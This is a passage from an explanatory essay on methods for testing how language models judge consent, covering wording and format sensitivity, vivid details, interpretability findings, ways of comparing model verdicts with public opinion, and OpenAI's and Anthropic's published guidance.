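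Showing the versions together is still useful because it can reveal that a model understands the distinction but doesn't apply it without the comparison. For example, a model may reject Maya's consent in the control version when it sees that version alone, yet correctly explain, when it sees both, why her consent is invalid only in the version where she is deceived. Separate sessions are the better guide to how the model would judge a single real case, since people who ask about one seldom supply a matched alternative.

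The format of the request must stay the same across versions, because changing it can change the verdict. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models chose one of five verdicts on who was at fault. On 100 unaltered stories, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions to the system prompt, a separate message that sets up the conversation, changed 22.5%.

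When the researchers sent the story without any instructions, 55% of the verdicts differed from those in the standard format. Some of that difference may come from the scoring, because another model had to turn the free-form advice into one of the five verdicts. Two people who did the same task agreed on only 66% of a sample. The changes in the other two formats don't depend on this scoring step, because the models chose a verdict themselves.

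### How much harmless rewording changes

Even with a good control version, a model may judge two texts differently because of their wording. No study found so far measures this effect for consent alone, but several measure how much wording changes models' other moral judgments.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also altered the stories. They had another model rewrite each of 2,939 conflicts in 11 ways, and collected about 129,000 judgments from the four models.

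| Change to the story | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather | 7.5% |
| A hint about who is to blame, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
| A different point of view, such as telling the story in the third person | 24.3% |

They compare these rates with how often the models disagreed with themselves on unaltered stories, which was 8.3% on average. That baseline is too high for judging the small edits, which had a rate of 7.5%. The 8.3% is the share of stories on which three runs did not all agree, while the 7.5% comes from comparing a single run on the edited story with the majority of those three. If a model's verdict on a story varies between two answers, one extra run will disagree with the majority only a third to two thirds as often as three runs fail to agree. The comparable noise rate is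 therefore about 3% to 5.5%, so even trivial edits probably changed some verdicts.

The effect of point of view is large by either calculation, so if one version of Maya's story begins "Maya was offered a place in a trial", the other should not begin "I was offered a place in a trial". The hints about blame are harder to interpret, because a friend's opinion, or an admission that the narrator has done this before, may be real evidence. Some hints also had the opposite of the intended effect. Narrators who insisted they had done nothing wrong received more blame.

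Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) report much larger changes in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*. They tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, as agents in three simulated jobs. In the first, the agent monitors a chemical plant and must decide whether to stop a leak without its manager's approval. In the second, it must decide whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer, and in the third, how openly to answer a question about data privacy.

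The researchers wrote each scenario in five ways without changing the numbers or the morally relevant facts, and ran each wording 100 times at each of five levels of seriousness. In the worst case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took a particular action 99 percentage points more often under one wording than under another. For eight of the nine models, the gap between wordings exceeded 50 points in at least one scenario.

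These scenarios were deliberately hard, with two defensible options each, and the models took actions instead of giving verdicts. A flat lie about nerve damage may produce steadier answers, which would fit Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's finding that verdicts changed most on stories where the model was already unsure. But the result shows why a standard error of 6 points can be badly misleading. It measures how much the answers would vary if the researcher ran the same text again, but doesn't measure how much they would vary with a different wording.

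The researcher can deal with this by rewriting Maya's whole story several times and making a control and a deceived version from each wording. Suppose this produces the following percentages of "permissible" answers.

| Wording | Control | Deceived | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 15 | 25 |
| Rewrite 1 | 55 | 20 | 35 |
| Rewrite 2 | 35 | 25 | 10 |
| Rewrite 3 | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| Rewrite 4 | 45 | 30 | 15 |

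The control version alone ranges from 35 to 60, although nothing relevant has changed. This 25-point range is as large as the original difference between the control and deceived versions. A researcher who took the control version from one rewrite and the deceived version from another could have found a difference as small as 5 points or as large as 45.

Within each wording, however, the deceived version always scores lower. The average difference is 27 points, and the differences have a standard deviation of 16. Libert and colleagues subtract the variance that random answers would produce from the variance between wordings. Applied to the differences here, the same correction gives

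√(257.5 − 39.6) ≈ 15

where 257.5 is the variance of the five differences and 39.6 is the average variance expected from 100 runs per version. Most of the variation therefore comes from the wording. With only five wordings, a 95% range for the average effect is about 7 to 47 points, much wider than the 13 to 37 calculated from the original text. Running the original another thousand times would not make it any narrower, but writing more versions would.

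The researcher can count flips the same way across a large set of stories. Suppose the usual verdict flips in 18 of 40 stories between the control and deceived versions, and in 7 of 40 between two harmless wordings of the control version. The deceived version then produces about 11 more flips than rewording alone would be expected to cause.

### Vivid descriptions

Some changes of wording are hard to classify as either harmless or relevant. A writer might describe Maya's possible injury as "lasting nerve damage" in one version and say in another that her hands could become too numb to hold her daughter's. The injury is the same, but the second description is more upsetting.

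Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, measured how changing the context of moral dilemmas affects the judgments of 22 models. Their dilemmas ask whether to break a moral rule, for example by killing the leader of a gang to save hostages. They added vivid descriptions of suffering to 138 dilemmas, spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule in 269, and replaced a stranger with a relative or friend in 178. The available actions and their main outcomes stayed the same. Most average shifts were 5 to 15 percentage points towards breaking the rule.

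In these dilemmas, breaking the rule would relieve the suffering, so a vivid description gives a reason to break it. In Maya's story, the trial would cause the suffering, so a vivid description might make a model judge her joining more harshly. Sauter and Schirmer did not test that. Their results still show that the upsetting details should be identical in all versions, because an effect of 10 or 15 points would be a large part of the 25 points in the example.

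Vivid descriptions also shifted people's answers, by an average of 10.5 points in a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, so not every such shift is a fault peculiar to language models. Sauter and Schirmer also found that a model could agree with people about the basic dilemmas without changing its answers where they did. Agreement on Maya's honest version would therefore be poor evidence that a model responds to the lie as people do.

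Researchers can also test for a reaction to alarming material by placing that material outside the story. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) describes tests that put an irrelevant passage before a moral dilemma, with a control that omits the passage. A researcher could put an unrelated report of a swindle before the honest version of Maya's story. If the model then judged her consent less valid than it did without the report, its reaction to dishonesty would be affecting its judgment of her consent.

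### Changes that a model overlooks

Besides changing its verdict for the wrong reason, a model may keep the same verdict because it has missed a change that matters. The control and deceived versions are nearly identical, so a model that focuses more on familiar phrases than on their meaning might treat them as the same story.

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) tested this with 30 short descriptions of behavior from earlier psychological studies. They changed a few words in each to greatly alter its meaning. For example, someone who cut off an elder's beard "to shame him" now did so "to shave him", and a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners became one to release rightfully convicted prisoners. Each of 374 Americans rated either the original or the altered descriptions on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical)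 to +4 (extremely ethical).

| Rater | Average change in rating |
|---|---|
| People | 2.20 |
| CENTAUR, a model trained on answers from psychological experiments | 1.25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.18 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.42 |

When the description of the prisoner campaign was altered, people's average rating of it fell from 2.60 to −1.35, while GPT-4o mini's barely changed, from 3.86 to 3.81. The models' ratings correlated with people's at .97 or higher on the original descriptions, but only at .46 to .64 on the altered ones.

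Unlike harmless paraphrases, these alterations should change a good model's rating, as when the prisoners turn out to be guilty, so the small shifts are a failure. Some of the altered sentences look like typing errors, and a model might have responded as if they had been corrected, although the instructions included a warning that surprising words were not mistakes. Newer models may handle the altered wording better. None of the 30 descriptions tests judgments about consent.

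If a model gives similar verdicts on the control and deceived versions of Maya's story, it may have missed the deception, or it may have detected it but given it no weight. The factual question about what Maya knew can help distinguish these explanations. The researcher can also state what she knew in a full sentence in each version, instead of changing a single word such as "aware" to "unaware".

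### Looking inside the model

A researcher might avoid these problems by examining the model's internal workings. If some part of the model dealt specifically with moral questions, the researcher could check whether that part produced the verdict on Maya.

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, looked for such parts in 14 fairly small models that anyone can download. They used 227 pairs of short phrases, which five human annotators checked. In 80 pairs, the phrases differ morally (for example, comforting or mocking a crying child). In 107, they differ by another standard, such as prudence (inspecting or forgetting a tent before a camping trip) or etiquette. The remaining 40 are about how good a thing is rather than anyone's conduct. The models completed each phrase with and without the word "morally" at the end.

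The researchers focused on attention heads, the parts of a model that bring in information from earlier words. They ran the model on the worse phrase of a pair, replaced one head's output with its output for the better phrase, and measured how much the answer changed. An earlier search had picked out ten heads in each model that seemed to respond to morality. On the new pairs, these heads accounted for about the same share of the effect in moral cases as in non-moral cases such as prudence and etiquette. The ratio of the two shares was 1.00 with the word "morally" and 0.90 without it.

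Without that word, the heads did just as much when the phrases described winning or losing a raffle, where nobody does anything right or wrong. A model's negative answer about Maya, who was deceived, could similarly come from a general response to something bad happening to her. When asked what kind of matter a phrase concerned, though, the models gave the annotators' answer 81% to 92% of the time, so they don't necessarily confuse what is morally wrong with what is merely bad.

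Liga and colleagues also examined features, which are patterns of internal activity that researchers extract and try to interpret. Features that seemed to detect moral content mostly detected the word "morally". They responded almost as strongly to a phrase about a harvest after steady rain as to a moral phrase, as long as the harvest phrase ended with "is morally". So if such a feature is active when a model is asked whether Maya's treatment is "morally permissible", that is little evidence of how the model judges her consent.

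A badly matched control can make an effect seem more specific to morality than it is. In one model in the study, replacing a head's output had on average 2.25 times as much effect on moral pairs as on comparison pairs that described neutral things, ended in different words and called for different answers. The ratio fell to 1.03 when the comparison pairs described someone's conduct and had the same ending and possible answers as the moral pairs, so nearly all of the apparent difference had come from something other than morality.

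Consent is one of six ways in which the moral pairs differ, along with harm, fairness, honesty, property and loyalty, and the main results combine all six. The models also completed short phrases rather than answering questions about stories, so larger models in ordinary conversations may work differently. A study of consent could use the same method on pairs that differ only in whether a person agreed, and compare the results with those for pairs that differ only in whether something bad happens to the person.

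## Verdicts where informed people disagree

Nearly everyone considers Maya's consent under the manager's threat invalid, so a researcher can mark a model wrong for accepting it. There is no such agreement on whether consent is valid in the cases of the $60,000 trial payment and the $30,000 kidney sale, so the researcher must decide what makes an answer good before grading them.

Suppose users ask a model whether the buyer of Maya's kidney acts permissibly, and 55% of people think he does. The model could reproduce the spread of human opinion, give the verdict that the arguments best support and state how confident it is, or set out the considerations and leave the verdict to the user.

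| Standard | What a good model would do |
|---|---|
| Match the spread of opinion | Answer "yes" in about 55% of runs and "no" in the rest |
| Give the best-supported verdict | Give the same verdict every time, such as "probably yes", with a confidence of perhaps 65% |
| Leave the verdict to the user | Explain the main arguments on both sides and stop there |

These standards conflict. A model that gives its best verdict in every run will match public opinion badly whenever the public is divided.

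### The case for each standard

When researchers use a model in place of survey participants, its answers should vary as people's do. But an individual user sees only one answer. Whether he gets a "yes" or a "no" about the kidney sale is close to a coin toss, and he can't tell from either answer that people disagree.

The majority may also be mistaken. Most of the Americans Sommers surveyed judged consent valid even when it was obtained through lies that most specialists think invalidate it. The distribution of verdicts depends on who is asked. People in Chennai who have sold a kidney, for example, might judge the buyer differently from people who have never needed the money.

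A model that gives the best-supported verdict can give better arguments more weight. The argument that poverty alone invalidates Maya's consent would also imply that the appendicitis patient's consent is invalid, so it deserves little weight however popular it is. A verdict also gives users who have to make a decision an answer they can question.

The main weakness is that nobody can fully check the stated confidence. We can test a forecaster's 70% chances of rain by counting how many of those days were wet, but no later event will show whether the buyer acted permissibly. A researcher can check whether a model that is 65% confident in "permissible" is 35% confident in "not permissible", and whether these figures stay roughly the same when the question is reworded without changing its meaning. A model could pass both checks and still be badly overconfident.

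A model has reason to leave the verdict to users, because they may know more about their own lives and have to live with the result. Maya knows how much she fears numb hands and how close she is to eviction. Two people in her position could reasonably make different choices.

However, a list of considerations can make a weak argument look as good as a strong one. A LessWrong post, *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, objects that presenting "both sides" is not good enough when the stakes are high, and proposes that models separate facts from values. A model can report what experiments found about whether $60,000 stops people from weighing a risk, but no experiment can answer whether valid consent requires Maya to use her capacity. A model would help her more by stating the evidence firmly and acknowledging that the philosophical question is open than by treating both as matters of opinion.

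### Measuring the distance from public opinion

A common way to compare a model's answers with people's is the total variation distance. Let *pᵢ* be the share of people who give answer *i*, and *qᵢ* the share of the model's runs that give it. The distance is

½ Σ |*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*|

If 55% of people and 98% of a model's runs call the kidney sale permissible, this gives

½(|0.55 − 0.98| + |0.45 − 0.02|) = 0.43

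A distance of 0 means the model and the public give each answer in the same proportions, and 1 means they have no answers in common. Here, 43 of every 100 runs would have to change for the model to match the public.

A model that always gives the same answer to this question will have a distance of at least 0.45 from the public, because at least 45% of people answer differently. If 95% of people agreed, a model that always gave their answer would have a distance of only 0.05. Small distances mean little in small samples, because with 100 people and 100 runs, chance alone would produce an average distance of about 0.06 even if the model matched the public perfectly.

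A researcher can also reduce the distance without improving the model. A language model gives each possible next word a probability and picks one at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly it favors the likeliest words. If the model answers in one word and its odds of choosing "permissible" are *o* at a temperature of 1, then at temperature *T* they are

*o*^(1/*T*)

The odds at 98% are 49 to 1. At a temperature of 2 they fall to 7 to 1, so the model answers "permissible" 87.5% of the time and its distance from the public's 55% shrinks to about 0.33. At a temperature of about 19, the model would match the public's figure, even though its knowledge of kidneys and people would be unchanged. That temperature would also push its answers to settled questions towards an even split. A fair test therefore uses one temperature for many questions, including some on which nearly everyone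 agrees.

The distance also depends on how the researcher treats answers that give no verdict. Suppose the model answers "permissible" in 20 runs, answers "not permissible" in 10 and declines to choose in 70, while the people in the survey had to choose. The distance is 0.70 if the researcher counts declining as a third answer, but only 0.12 if she drops those runs. Yet the 70 runs may be the best ones by the standard that leaves the verdict to the user.

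### What an average of 4 can mean

Ratings can hide disagreement altogether. For example, two groups of 100 people might rate the validity of Maya's consent to the sale on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Rate it 1 | Rate it 4 | Rate it 7 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided group | 50 | 0 | 50 | 4 |
| Uncertain group | 0 | 100 | 0 | 4 |

The two groups have the same average, but the total variation distance between them is 1. Everyone in the first group may be certain, while nobody in the second commits to a verdict. Even a single 4 could mean either "I don't know" or a confident judgment that the consent is partially valid, which is the view Bajaj and Tomlin defend about threats from third parties.

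Likewise, an average of 4 across a model's runs could come from a model that always answers 4 or from one that switches between 1 and 7. Researchers can tell these apart by publishing how often each rating occurs and asking for confidence separately. Total variation distance is also limited on such scales, because it treats the difference between 3 and 4 the same as the difference between 1 and 7.

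### The "correct answer" effect

Some older models' answers hardly varied on questions that divide people. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, repeated 14 psychology studies with a version of GPT-3.5, running each about 1,000 times. They compared the results with those of Many Labs 2, a large project that had repeated the same studies with people.

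The researchers could not run their planned analysis in six of the studies, because the model gave the same answer to at least one central question in nearly every run. They called this the "correct answer" effect, since the model answered as if a disputed question had one correct answer. They set the threshold at 99% of runs, which they admit is arbitrary. They had expected the answers to vary at the default temperature of 1, which they used.

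The table shows some of these questions, with the total variation distance worked out from the published percentages.

| Answer | People | GPT-3.5 | Distance | GPT-3.5 with the options reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is permissible to push a man in front of a trolley to save five people | 17% | 0% | 0.17 | Under 1% |
| I would let a supermarket commercial use footage of me | 54% | 99.7% | 0.46 | 92% |
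| I would choose a kiss from a film star over $50 | 51% | 100% | 0.49 | 100% |
| I would choose a 1% chance of the kiss over a 1% chance of $50 | 47% | 100% | 0.53 | 54% |

The commercial is the closest of these to consent, but the question was whether the respondent would agree, not whether anyone's agreement was valid. The trolley question has the smallest distance, even though GPT-3.5's answers were uniform, because most people also object to pushing the man. When given a random age, race, religion and education, the model still condemned the push in all 982 runs.

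Reversing the order of the options made more difference, changing three of the nine uniform answers. GPT-3.5 chose the last option almost every time, so it described itself as strongly conservative in 99.6% of runs with one order and strongly liberal in 99.3% with the other. Averaging the two orders would have made the model look evenly split between left and right. A result near the middle can therefore come from choosing by position rather than from division or uncertainty.

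The effect did not extend to every moral question. In 36% of runs, GPT-3.5 allowed someone to divert the trolley onto one person, and GPT-4's ratings of consent may have varied slightly more than people's.

Uniform answers are also not always a fault. Park and colleagues told the model to reply with a single letter and no explanation. A model that was 60% confident in one option, and always gave the answer it thought most likely, would have chosen that option in every run and had no way to express its doubt. Their results are evidence against using GPT-3.5 in place of survey participants, but they do not show how confident the model was.

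### Are newer models more varied?

The best recent evidence comes from Sauter and Schirmer, who gave 22 models dilemmas about whether to break a moral rule. Each model answered each dilemma 60 times, with three wordings, both orders of the options and ten repeats of each combination at a temperature of 1. For 19 of the models, the median probability of breaking the rule was below one half. Newer models from most developers tended to be below a quarter, whereas in 2023 Scherrer and colleagues, who wrote the original dilemmas, had found older models close to an even split.

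A habit of choosing the last option cannot explain this, because it would average out to 50% across the two orders. The newer models seem more decisive, but a model that breaks the rule in a quarter of its runs goes against its usual answer in 15 of the 60, so its answers are much less uniform than GPT-3.5's.

Greater decisiveness has not brought the models' verdicts close to people's. Sauter and Schirmer sorted 20 of the dilemmas by whether the people they surveyed leaned towards breaking the rule, leaned against it or were roughly evenly divided, and sorted each model's answers the same way. GPT-4o mini matched people's category on 65% of the dilemmas and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 50%. This difference of three dilemmas is weak evidence of which model is closer to people.

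A steady answer doesn't show that a model has a settled view, because harmless rewording can reverse it. Libert and colleagues found this with Claude Sonnet 4.6. None of these studies asked about payment for a drug trial or a kidney, so we don't yet know how much current models vary on Maya's cases.

### Statements about surrogacy

Surrogacy is more like a kidney sale than trolley problems are. A woman accepts risks to her body for someone else's benefit, sometimes for money, and people disagree about whether this should be legal. In *CIVICS*, Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues (2024) collected 699 statements on disputed social questions in five languages, mostly from governments, news agencies and campaign groups. Only 33 are about surrogacy, 27 in English and six in Italian. The models they tested are now old.

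They first examined seven base models, which can continue a text but have not been further trained as chatbots. For each statement, they asked three questions such as "Is the following statement true?" and three with reversed wording, such as "Is the following statement false?" They recorded agreement or disagreement only when a majority of the answers supported it. All seven models agreed with the English statements on surrogacy more often than they disagreed, but three (DeepSeek 67B, Llama 3 70B and Qwen 1.5 72B) disagreed with the Italian ones more often than they agreed.

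The Italian statements are not translations of the English ones, and a single statement makes up a sixth of the Italian total, so these results do not establish that the models are more conservative about surrogacy in Italian. The pattern also depended on the question. When the researchers named the topic and asked about the "values expressed" in each statement, DeepSeek and Llama agreed with the Italian statements more often than they disagreed, and Qwen was evenly balanced.

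The researchers then asked five chatbots for longer answers. One of the five, Command-R, also classified all the answers and counted 351 refusals. Only three of these, under 1%, concerned surrogacy, although nearly 5% of the statements did. The chatbots therefore rarely refused to discuss surrogacy, but they did not always interpret a statement the same way. Command-R accepted a statement that a surrogate is the child's legal parent at birth and gave the United Kingdom as an example. Mistral replied that this was not universally true, because the law differs between countries.

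The two chatbots may not have disagreed about any moral question. Two models could also give different verdicts on Maya's kidney without disagreeing morally, if one answers for Iran and the other for the United States. Agreeing with a statement about surrogacy is also different from judging that a particular woman validly consented, which Pistilli and colleagues did not ask about.

### What developers ask of their models

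OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which users cannot override, from defaults, which they can. Objectivity is a default that should change only when someone explicitly asks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules of an earlier version, including one about presenting perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion. A model that follows these defaults would explain both sides of the debate over kidney sales and write the strongest case for a market if the user asked for it.

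This is close to leaving the verdict to the user, and OpenAI gives similar reasons. It writes that there is often "no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree", and that intelligence alone does not determine how to trade one value against another. It also values people's autonomy and does not want to train models to obey or reject instructions based on its own view of what is good for society.

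One of its examples is a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan without first demanding an ethical justification. By analogy, it should help write an accurate and lawful advertisement for Maya's $60,000 trial without making the company defend the payment.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025) also commits the company not to allow its models to be used for manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. For products such as ChatGPT, it adds that people should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. If Maya asks ChatGPT about the trial, the 1 in 200 risk is clearly that kind of information.

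Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which in January 2026 replaced a 2023 document of the same name, relies more on judgment than on fixed rules. It does not define good values as a fixed list, and Anthropic wants its Claude models to reason carefully where people are uncertain or disagree about morality. Anthropic also wants Claude to speak frankly, without hedging everything, and to treat users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them.

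According to Lawfare, a publication on law and security, the constitution also prescribes "professional reticence" on contested political and social questions, which means presenting balanced perspectives instead of advocating one. Together, these principles suggest that Claude could tell Maya frankly what worries it about her plan to sell a kidney, but give a voter a balanced account of whether the law should allow such sales.

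Lawfare describes the constitution's emphasis on privacy and self-determination as distinctively Western and liberal. Someone who thinks people should not treat their bodies as property may not see Maya's choice as the natural starting point for judging an organ sale.

Both companies present these documents as aims and acknowledge that their models may not meet them, so researchers still have to test how a model actually judges Maya's consent.

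### Does the guidance settle the payment and kidney cases?

The guidance is clearest about what a model should help people do. OpenAI's hard rules require models to avoid behavior that could violate the law, so a model should not find Maya a kidney buyer in the United States. This rule doesn't imply that the model should call the sale immoral or her consent invalid.

None of these principles sets a sum above which a trial payment impairs judgment. Autonomy doesn't settle the amount either, because both sides appeal to it. Someone who would allow the $60,000 can say that Maya should decide for herself, and a critic can reply that the money prevents her from doing so. The same difficulty arises in the kidney debate, where supporters of a market want to respect the seller's choice, while Rippon worries that people would then have to justify keeping both kidneys.

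The two companies' guidance also mainly concerns the autonomy of the user, who may not be the person whose consent is in doubt. If Maya asks whether to join the trial, leaving the decision to her respects her right to make it. But if the recruiter asks whether her hasty "yes" to $60,000 is good enough, deferring to him would leave the verdict to someone with an interest in accepting her answer. A more useful reply would tell him to have Maya explain the risk in her own words and to give her a day to reconsider. People on either side of the payment dispute could support that advice.
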